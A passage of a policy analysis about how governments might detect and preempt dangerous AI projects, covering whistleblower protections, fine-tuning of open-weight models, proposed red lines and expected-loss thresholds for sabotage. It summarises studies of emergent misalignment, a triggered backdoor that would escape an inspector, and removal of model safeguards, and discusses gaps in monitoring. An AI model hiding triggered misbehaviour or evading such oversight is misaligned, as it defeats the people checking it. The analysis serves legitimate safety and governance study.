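Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies, although Meta and Google DeepMind shared some details. The Index's reviewers found that several companies behaved worse than their policies suggested. Meta, for example, enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

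California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to their managers, the state's attorney general or the federal authorities. Large developers must also give staff a way to raise concerns anonymously. If Greywater were in California, an electrician there would have to rely on the state's general protection for employees who report illegal conduct.

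Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors as well as employees, so it should help people who work for Mistral. Britain has no special law for AI, but its general whistleblower law protects workers, including Google DeepMind's staff in London, who report crimes or dangers to health and safety.

These laws do little to protect employees of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai in China. Someone there who took safety concerns to a foreign government could face prosecution under China's secrecy laws. The Western laws aren't designed to help foreign governments either. If Greywater were in California, an engineer there could safely report it to the state's attorney general, but SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she reported it to the Chinese government instead.

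## Small groups and modified open-weight models

Whistleblower laws can help only if someone is in a position to report a project. A five-person team that privately fine-tunes an open-weight model may have no employees, safety policy or outside testers. It also needs very little of the equipment that makes a large project detectable, because another developer has already done most of the training.

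### Someone else has already done the training

Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, took $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A group with a hundred H100s running at 35% of their top speed would need about four and a half years to do that much computation, but it could download the finished model in an afternoon.

Heat, power use and chip purchases are poor signs of a small group modifying an open-weight model. Those traces come from the developer that trained the original model, possibly years earlier and in another country. A hundred H100s are far too few to detect in satellite images.

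Many groups would need far less than that. The usual estimate for training is six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Suppose a group fine-tunes a model with 32 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. One pass through the examples takes

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{6}) \approx 5.8 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP,}$$

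which a single H100 could do in about half an hour.

A well-funded group would still be hard to detect. With $1 million, it could rent about 230 H100s for ninety days at $2 an hour each. They would draw roughly 0.3 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches to become much less reliable below 10 megawatts.

### What fine-tuning can change

Anyone who has a model's parameters can remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps its model private can watch for misuse and ban customers, but it loses those options permanently once it publishes the parameters.

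Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable. To find out how much, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss-120b for harm before OpenAI released it. They imagined an attacker with expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers would have.

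The modified model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. But it did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on only one of the company's four biology tests, and worse on the other three. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill, and worse than o3 on cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" on its own danger scale, and its safety advisers concluded that the modified model was also below "High," according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

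This is decent evidence that fine-tuning didn't turn an ordinary model into an exceptional one. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model, but it published its method and had SecureBio run some of the tests. The larger limitation is that the result applies only to gpt-oss. The gpt-oss-120b model scores about 141 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released eight months later, scores about 152. A group that starts from a stronger model may need to add much less capability.

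Wallace and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning could make the model better at improving AI. They thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this. If they are right, small groups are a greater worry for cyberattacks and biological weapons than for an intelligence recursion.

A group can also change a model's alignment without meaning to. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about power, violence or the treatment of humans. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in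 the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone didn't cause it.

Other researchers have since produced the same effect with other kinds of training data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found it in a model with only half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so a model can answer one question badly and the next one well. None of the several training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well while leaving the model clearly better aligned. They could partly predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning which questions it would answer badly afterwards, which might eventually help careful developers.

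A model is easy to catch if a fifth of its answers express a desire to enslave humans, and expressing that desire is different from acting on it. Betley and colleagues also trained a more worrying version to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular phrase. Its misaligned answers appeared only when the phrase was present, so an inspector who didn't know the phrase would probably have cleared the model.

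The finding means that an analyst can't judge how dangerous a small group's project is from the group's intentions. A team that only wants a cheaper programming assistant could fine-tune a model on carelessly chosen examples and make it misaligned without knowing it.

### How soon small groups could have a frontier capability

A small group can use a capability once someone publishes a model that has it. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap in capability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

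The lag seems somewhat longer on cybersecurity. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, matched closed models from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated attacks against whole networks. Barry reported in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

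The newest estimates, which Raschka calculated on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Suppose a closed model released at the start of December 2026 is the first that can do something dangerous. The table adds each lag to that date.

| Lag | Basis | When a small group could download a match |
|---|---|---|
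| 3 months | Raschka, best recent model | March 2027 |
| 4 months | Epoch AI, general capability | April 2027 |
| 4 to 7 months | AISI, cybersecurity | April to July 2027 |
| 9 months | Tom's Hardware, if the gap widens | September 2027 |

The group would also need hardware that can run the model. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. On that estimate, the capability would reach a single home computer between June and December 2027. Epoch AI cautions that developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the real lag may be longer.

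These dates assume that the new capability spreads at the average speed, but some capabilities might not. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured, and AISI warns that its lag estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Limited access to chips may also lengthen the lag. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it can't get enough chips.

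The small groups' lag also starts from the public release. If Greywater's owners first used their model privately for three months, a rival that learned of it on the first day of private use would have seven to ten months before small groups could match the model at hacking, and a rival that learned of it at the public release would have four to seven.

Sabotaging Greywater might not delay small groups at all. They would get their models from whichever company published one, and a company that had made its own progress would still publish on schedule. Sabotage would delay small groups only if the publisher had been copying Greywater's model through distillation, or if it had no other leading model to learn from.

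### What a small group still can't do cheaply

Small groups can download a strong model, but running thousands of copies of it takes a lot of chips. If eight H100s can run forty AI agents at once, a group would need 2,000 H100s to run the 10,000 copies in Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an intelligence recursion. The real number of agents per chip depends heavily on the model.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) uses prices that come to about $50,000 for each H100, including its share of servers and networking. The group would have to spend about $100 million to buy 2,000 H100s, or $96,000 a day to rent them at $2 an hour each. That rules out most small groups. But 2,000 H100s draw only about 2.8 megawatts, so an analyst would be more likely to notice the spending than the building that houses the chips.

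Many kinds of harm don't require running thousands of copies of a model. In AISI's tests, a full attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though neither model got as far as the best closed models. A criminal group could afford hundreds of attempts.

A group might also want to train its own large model without a large data centre. In distributed training, many small sites each train a copy of the same model and periodically exchange updates over the internet. Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, simulated this with every site kept below the size at which MIRI's draft treaty would require registration. He estimates that a developer with 625 sites and $441 million of hardware could do as much useful training as Meta did for Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest published model. Only about 15% of the computation would be useful, because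 the copies diverge between exchanges. Greywater could do the same training in under two weeks.

An operation like that would be expensive and conspicuous. It would have to buy or rent 625 premises, install chips in all of them and keep the chips running for up to two years. Suppose three people at each site understand enough to report it, and each has a 0.5% chance of doing so, the figure used earlier for secret projects. The chance that at least one of these 1,875 people reports it is then over 99.9%, compared with about 2.5% for a five-person group.

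Rahman's cheaper cases are less reassuring. He estimates that a developer could match the training computation of DeepSeek-V3 with seven sites and $6.3 million of hardware, and exceed the draft treaty's limit on training with two sites and $1.6 million. V3 was a strong model two years ago, and a similar amount of computation can now produce a more capable one. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took less than twice as much computation as training V3, and by its index Kimi K2.5 is nearly as capable as GPT-5.

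These figures come from a simulation. The largest real run of this kind that Rahman cites used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 1/80 of the Llama figure. He expects the precise estimates to be least reliable for the biggest runs. He also assumes the developer has the skill to design a leading model, which most small groups lack.

Small groups currently have little reason to try distributed training, since they can download better models than they could train. Distributed training would matter more if governments stopped companies from publishing strong models.

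### Which signals remain

When a group rents chips, the cloud company knows how many it rented, for how long, and who paid. Governments could require cloud companies to verify customers' identities and report suspicious customers, much as banks do. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only two include such checks.

Customer checks would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 50,000 customers rent enough chips to modify a strong model and ten of them are dangerous. If the check flags eight of those ten and 2% of the rest, it will flag about 1,000 harmless customers, and fewer than 1% of the flagged customers will be dangerous. A flag would be far too weak to justify sabotage, but it could justify calling the customer to ask what they are working on.

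A group that owns its chips doesn't need a cloud company. Governments could keep a register of who owns each AI chip, and Rahman rates a register that also checks chips' locations as highly effective against non-state developers. But most existing chips can't report their location, and engineers can't add that ability to many of them. A register of AI chips would also leave out gaming cards, so although a good one might reveal a buyer of a hundred H100s, it would miss a buyer of one gaming card.

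Financial investigators could also look for unexplained spending. Rahman compares this to how banks catch customers who split a large deposit into small ones to avoid reporting rules. It should work well against someone who buys $441 million of hardware in small batches, but it won't catch someone who fine-tunes a model for a few hundred dollars, because spending that small doesn't stand out.

Careless groups can reveal themselves online. Some people publish models after removing the safeguards, so investigators can see who is doing this and how well the models work. A group may also advertise its model to criminals or ask for help on a forum, and investigators can infiltrate these places as they already do for other crimes. A group that keeps quiet avoids this exposure, and downloads reveal very little because anyone can copy a published model and pass it on. Rahman thinks that monitoring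 internet traffic would be close to useless even against a large distributed operation.

All of these signals are more likely to reveal groups that are big, careless or talkative. A project that accidentally builds a misaligned AI might be none of these, and its members would not be hiding any wrongdoing that an informant could report.

### Whether preemption makes sense against an unknown number of groups

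Nobody knows how many groups could turn an open-weight model into something dangerous. Suppose there are 2,000, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86.$$

If a government finds and stops half of the groups at random, the chance falls only to 63%. Stopping 90% of them would lower it to 18%. One successful act of sabotage against a single leading project might remove most of the danger for a few months, but a government facing thousands of small groups can catch most of them and still expect to fail.

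Acting against a particular group can make sense when there is specific evidence, such as a tip from a member or messages about a planned attack. If the group is in the government's own country, the police can get a warrant, and a mistaken search is unlikely to start a war. $C$, the cost of stopping the project, is therefore much lower than it is for sabotaging a foreign data centre, so the same expected loss can justify acting on weaker evidence. If the group is abroad, the government needs help from the authorities there, and may not get it.

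A government could instead act before anyone publishes the model. Only a few companies release open-weight models near the frontier, and they are much easier to identify than the groups that download the models. A government could require these companies to do what OpenAI did with gpt-oss: try to make the model dangerous, and publish it only if the attempt failed. But the rule would have to cover China, where many of the strongest open-weight models come from. Even in the United States, oversight of such models appears limited. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks apparently left them out.

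Keeping strong models private would also take them away from defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. Hospitals and small companies can run an open-weight model without sending their data to anyone.

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users. His interpretation covers only hacking, not other dangers from AI.

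AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses during the months before anyone can download an equally good model without safeguards. To do this, they need to know roughly which abilities are coming and when, but not which groups are dangerous.

For some weaknesses, defenders have much less time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use the published code of Firefox security fixes to build working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. No government could find everyone with $1,000 and a copy of GLM-5.3, but Firefox's developers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

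## Proposed criteria for an intolerable threat

To decide whether to stop Greywater, a government needs some idea of what counts as dangerous enough. Most proposals are red lines, stated points whose crossing would trigger a response. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, argues that a red line works only if nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing it and outsiders can monitor it. He also warns against lines so close to the danger that nobody could respond in time. The table applies these three tests to the main proposals.

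| Proposed line | Does it track danger? | Can outsiders see someone cross it? | Does it leave time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the computation in a training run | Loosely, and less each year | Rarely, because they see the site and not the total | Yes, if developers need approval first |
| Cap on a site's computing speed | Loosely | Yes, at large sites | Months to years |
| Capability level in a company's safety policy | Fairly well, where good tests exist | Only if the company announces it | Depends on when the company tells anyone |
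| Ban on a behaviour, such as unapproved self-improvement | Closely | Usually only after an incident | Often not |
| Doubling of the pace of AI progress | Closely | Late, from released models | Probably months |
| Intelligence recursion | Closely | Only with spies or inside help | Months to years on central estimates, but possibly weeks |

### Limits on computation

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the limits on training compute in four draft agreements. MIRI's draft treaty forbids any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to build a "pause button" for AI, would forbid runs above $10^{25}$. Andrea Miotti and colleagues chose $10^{27}$, as did the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Greywater's ninety-day run, at $2.7 \times 10^{26}$, would be 27 times Al Ramiah's limit but only about a quarter of Miotti's and Aguirre's.

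Proposed limits on training computation differ by a factor of a thousand, which isn't surprising because nobody has measured how much computation makes a model dangerous. The strictest limit would forbid training gpt-oss-120b, which stayed below OpenAI's "High" danger level even when OpenAI tried to make it harmful. The loosest would allow about 200 times the computation used to train that model.

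Any fixed limit on computation also loosens over time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better software alone halves the computation needed for an equally capable model about every four and a half months. At that rate, a model that needs Greywater's entire run today would need 1/256 as much computation in three years, or about $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is the strictest limit anyone has proposed.

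Greywater would pass $10^{24}$ FLOP about eight hours after it started training. Outsiders couldn't detect that as it happened, so a training limit is useful mainly as a requirement that developers get approval before they start.

Miotti and Aguirre would also cap the computing speed of any one site, Miotti at $10^{19}$ FLOP a second and Aguirre at $10^{20}$. Outsiders can check speed more easily than total computation, because speed depends on the number of chips. Greywater's chips add up to $10^{20}$, which is exactly Aguirre's cap and ten times Miotti's. A cap would also slow a project down. At full speed, the largest site allowed under Miotti's cap would need over three years to perform $10^{27}$ FLOP, and the largest under Aguirre's would need about four months.

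But a site at Miotti's cap could have 10,000 H100s. At five AI agents per chip, the rate assumed earlier for small groups, it could run 50,000 agents, five times as many as in Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an intelligence recursion.

### Levels of capability

Companies prefer thresholds based on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, has two levels, High and Critical. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical for AI self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep doing so for several months.

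A level like this tracks danger better than computation does, but someone, usually the developer, has to judge whether a model has reached it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic made such a judgement about Claude Opus 4.6. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to conclude that the model couldn't easily replace junior researchers. The staff may well have been right, but a rival government couldn't repeat the survey and would have little reason to trust it.

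The developer also decides how to respond when a model reaches a threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model, with the full hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers. That may have been a sensible way to handle the risk, but it means that OpenAI responds to Critical by adding safeguards. No one has agreed that a project must stop at that point.

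*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) objects to companies setting these thresholds at all. It contrasts company thresholds with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, who thought experts should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. OpenAI's levels include no such figure, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the company would tolerate.

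Khlaaf and Myers West write mostly about military AI and call existential risk speculative, so they would probably also reject most arguments for preemption. Their point about who decides still applies to preemption, because a state that sabotages Greywater for crossing a line the state chose itself has also decided, without asking anyone, how much risk other people should bear.

### Forbidden behaviour

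In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without people's explicit approval and help. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. Its examples of what to ban include AI systems that replicate themselves without permission and systems that people can't immediately shut down.

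These lines come closest to what people fear, but they are hard to apply. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that human approval is meaningless if the person approving doesn't understand the work. It quotes an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. Suppose Greywater's engineers approve 5,000 changes a week that AI systems wrote and other AI systems checked. Because a human approved every change, the owners can claim to have kept the scientists' rule, although nobody there could say what most of the changes do.

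Bodkin and colleagues propose a threshold that would be harder to meet in name only. Independent auditors inside the company would pick a piece of work, such as a change to the training recipe, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Those people would need to thoroughly understand its design and what the code does, but wouldn't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since the field often can't. If they failed, work on that component would stop until they understood it, and repeated failures would suspend the unit's releases. The result would be fairly clear, but only to auditors the company had let in.

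AI researchers disagree about red lines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them, mostly from leading companies and universities, in late summer 2025. One called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another thought that the more concrete a line becomes, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to mark. For example, a ban on models that score above 90% on some test of research skill would be easy to check, but a developer could train a model that excels at research and never give it the test. Five of the 25 clearly preferred transparency rules, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed lines. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, so the views of those who agreed to talk may not be typical.

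### Measuring an intelligence recursion

An intelligence recursion requires fully autonomous AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from the AI-assisted research that the leading companies already do. The word "fully" makes the definition sharp, but a developer would reach full autonomy gradually.

Anthropic publishes the closest thing to a running measure of how much AI research is done by AI. It rates its own research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, in which Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 1% of the company's AI research in March 2026 and 26% in August. If the share followed a standard S-shaped curve through those two figures, it would reach 90% in about January 2027, but two data points are a poor basis for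 a forecast.

Even a score of 100% wouldn't be a recursion by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because a person would still be supervising every task. But a high score could mean that research had become much faster. If AI did a share $f$ of the work instantly and humans did the rest at their usual speed, research would go

$$\frac{1}{1 - f}$$

times as fast. That is 1.35 times at 26%, twice at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Real research doesn't divide so neatly, and experiments would still take time on the chips. Still, an analyst who saw the share creep from 90% to 99% might think little had changed when research had become several times faster.

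Anthropic also asks whether AI has doubled the overall pace of its progress for a sustained period. The answer depends heavily on how gains in staff productivity translate into overall progress. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough. If the fourfold figure is right, which Redwood's author doubts, Anthropic was about a tenth of the way to its threshold by its own estimate and about four-fifths of the way by Redwood's.

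Outsiders could try to judge the pace from finished models instead. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Mythos Preview, argues from scores on Epoch AI's capability index that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. But in Epoch AI's data to September 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year over the previous two years, and GPT-6 Astra is close to that trend. One fast release isn't enough to establish a sustained speed-up, and a rival that waited for several more releases would lose months.

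OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks a skilled person would need a few days to finish. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to intervene. If those figures are right, OpenAI was not running a recursion in September.

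The developers measure all of this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for its index. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has said at what value of its measures it would limit its research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says outside evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" and warns that extreme scenarios might be hard to detect or rule out beforehand.

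Some better measures don't depend on a developer's opinion of its own models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to computing rather than salaries. An auditor could check the budget from Greywater's accounts. A foreign rival probably couldn't, and it might not be able to test the model either, since Greywater might not release it. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release.

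### Whether a vague line can deter

Delaney raises the objection that even a recursion is a fuzzy line, because a developer could approach it in the small steps that he and Wildeford describe. Suppose the share of Greywater's research that AI leads rises by three percentage points a month. A rival that tolerated 60% one month would have no special reason to act at 63% the next, and Greywater could reach 100% fourteen months later without any month standing out.

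Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat doesn't have to be precise. Besides America's vague threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, they cite laws that affect how people behave despite using undefined words like "reasonable". They accept that a threat to sabotage "AGI" would be too vague for anyone to know what to avoid. But they expect governments to clarify their positions in talks, and think a rival would learn from early, limited sabotage that it had gone too far. Delaney lists similar points in reply to his own objection. For example, Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its drones, and is probably more cautious as a result.

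The comparison with law is weak because rival states have no court to decide what was reasonable in each case and issue rulings that others can read. Covert sabotage is also a poor way to send a message. When a training run at Greywater fails, the engineers may spend a month looking for a bug and then start again. Even if they suspect a rival, they may not know whether it objected to the size of the run, the automated research or a new military contract.

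Vagueness does help with Delaney's small steps, though. If the rival has never named a figure, Greywater's owners can't stop just short of it, and every step carries some risk. If they thought there was a 5% chance of sabotage each month, they would expect about a 51% chance over the fourteen months, which could easily deter them. But this works only if the owners believe the rival has some idea of what they are doing.

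### How long a recursion would take

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply also depends on their expectation that a recursion would take months to years. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, published newer estimates in September 2026. Their estimates start when AI does all the research, and assume that better software makes the AI workforce larger or more capable, which speeds up further improvements. On their central figures, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which point a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

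By the same arithmetic, the pace would double only after nine or ten months. The hypothetical agency that needed twelve weeks to notice a recursion, confirm it and get a decision would still have more than a year before progress became ten times as fast. So the latest central estimate supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It depends on whether a growing AI workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, which economists express as a ratio, $r$. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues use central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the 90% range for two of them extends well below 1. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow progress.

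However, the calculation starts from today's pace of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches top researchers, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. If this change alone made progress ten times as fast, every later step in the timetable would take a tenth as long. The next tenfold increase would then arrive in under two months, before the agency had finished its twelve weeks.

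The larger problem for Hendrycks and Khoja is that a rival might start counting too late. Chan and colleagues expect companies to use new systems internally first, so much of the automation could be hidden from outsiders. If a rival noticed it only when Greywater released a surprisingly good model, most of the 17 months might already have passed.

Abecassis, who prefers to draw the line at chips and data centres, calls recursion about as late a point as anyone could choose. Bodkin and colleagues mention another early line, which Eli Lifland and colleagues proposed in 2026. Under it, a developer would have to wait a set time before using a new model for AI research. A six-month wait would limit Greywater to about two generations of models a year, however fast its AI systems could work. Inspectors on site could check compliance. A rival outside could only count the chips, and most sites with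 that many chips would be used for something else.

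## The cost of false alarms and of missed threats

A government that knew how long a recursion would take would still rarely be certain that Greywater had started one. It would have to decide how sure it needed to be before acting, and that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In Jackson's *Book Review Roundtable* on a history of American atomic espionage, the political scientist Joshua Rovner contrasts two cases. During the Second World War, wrongly believing that Germany was close to a bomb would have done the United States little harm, while dismissing a real German bomb could have been catastrophic. In Iraq, by contrast, a false alarm led to a war.

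### How likely a threat has to be

Let $p$ be the probability that Greywater is a real threat, and $L$ the loss if it is real and nobody stops it. Let $C$ be the cost of acting, which the government bears whether or not the threat is real. Let $s$ be the chance that the action succeeds. In the either-outcome argument, $s$ stood for the chance that a project is safe.

If the government does nothing, its expected loss is $pL$. If it acts, it pays $C$ and still suffers $L$ when the threat is real and the action fails, so its expected loss is $C + p(1-s)L$. Acting is better when

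$$C + p(1-s)L < pL, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{C}{sL}.$$

With $C = 10$, $L = 100$ and $s = 0.5$, the threshold is 20%. If Greywater has a 30% chance of being a threat, the expected loss is 30 from doing nothing and $10 + 15 = 25$ from acting. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 10 from doing nothing and 15 from acting.

The threshold rises quickly as action becomes less likely to succeed. If sabotage works one time in five, the government needs to be 50% sure that the project is dangerous. If it works less than one time in ten, the threshold is above 100%, so no evidence could justify sabotage.

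A strike succeeds only if it prevents the loss, which is harder than destroying a building. Suppose a strike is certain to destroy Greywater, but there is an 80% chance that another developer would cause the same disaster soon afterwards. Then $s$ is 0.2 and the threshold is 50%. If Greywater were the only project of its kind, $s$ would be 1 and the threshold would be 10%.

The rule needs a probability, but officials often want a verdict. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* warns that the wish for certainty can make intelligence estimates worse. If analysts report only that they "cannot confirm" a recursion at Greywater, they might mean 5% or 60%, and the government should do opposite things in the two cases. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman argues in *War and Chance* (2019) that the most important judgements in international politics also tend to be the most subjective. Nobody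 has a record of past recursions from which to calculate $p$, so two competent analysts could estimate 10% and 30% from the same evidence.

### When the possible loss is enormous

Someone who thinks AI could end humanity might set $L$ at a million instead of 100. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to one in 50,000. No analyst could be that sure that Greywater, or any other large data centre, was harmless. The government would have to sabotage every site whose purpose it couldn't establish. It would also have to shut down its own developers, who couldn't rule out a one-in-50,000 chance of disaster either.

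*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both states. If the states think the harm from catastrophe is only a little greater than the benefit of winning, and neither has much of a lead, both race. If they think the catastrophe is bad enough, each prefers to pause even if the other races. In between, each may want to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

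The 15% is a rough figure from surveys of researchers, and the model doesn't include attacking the other state as an option. Still, a government that believes $L$ is this high has a strong reason to restrain its own projects before attacking anyone else's. If it sabotages its rivals and keeps racing, it must trust its own developers far more than theirs.

Even a very large $L$ may also not justify an attack that could itself cause a disaster. Suppose sabotaging Greywater costs 10 and carries a 1% chance of nuclear war, which is ten times as bad as the worst Greywater could do ($1{,}000$ against $L = 100$). Then $C$ is 20 and the threshold doubles to 40%. With a 4% chance of war, $C$ is 50, the threshold is 100%, and the government should never act.

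Now suppose Greywater could do as much damage as a nuclear war, and both losses are so large that the direct cost of 10 hardly matters. If $w$ is the chance that the attack starts the war, the losses cancel out and the rule becomes roughly

$$p > \frac{w}{s}.$$

With $w = 5\%$ and $s = 0.5$, the government needs to be 10% sure if the two losses are equal, however large they are. Someone who thinks extinction would be a hundred times worse than nuclear war gets a threshold of 0.1%. So people who agree on how dangerous Greywater is can still disagree about sabotaging it, because they disagree about how much worse it would be for everyone to die than for most people to die.

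Leaders have accepted very large values of $w$. In October 1962 President Kennedy blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its missiles, and reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. NDU Press (2016) argues that the later history of the Cold War suggests he exaggerated the threat from those missiles. Soviet missiles could reach American cities for decades afterwards, and the United States survived. But its survival doesn't prove that the later danger was small, and Kennedy couldn't have known how it would turn out.

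The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects nuclear retaliation to remain a danger even to a state with AGI. To disarm a well-prepared rival, that state would have to find and destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons at once, in an operation nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The rival could also deploy decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state has less reason to fear conquest by Greywater's government, which lowers $L$. But if Greywater's government has nuclear weapons, attacking Greywater remains as dangerous as ever, which keeps $C$ high. Fearon's argument gives no reason to expect a smaller loss if Greywater's owners lose control of their system.

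### Why most flagged projects can be harmless

Dangerous projects may be rare, in which case even a good test would mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose a government is watching 40 projects, two of them dangerous. Its test catches 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 1.8 of the two dangerous projects and 3.8 of the 38 harmless ones, so only about 32% of the 5.6 flagged projects are dangerous.

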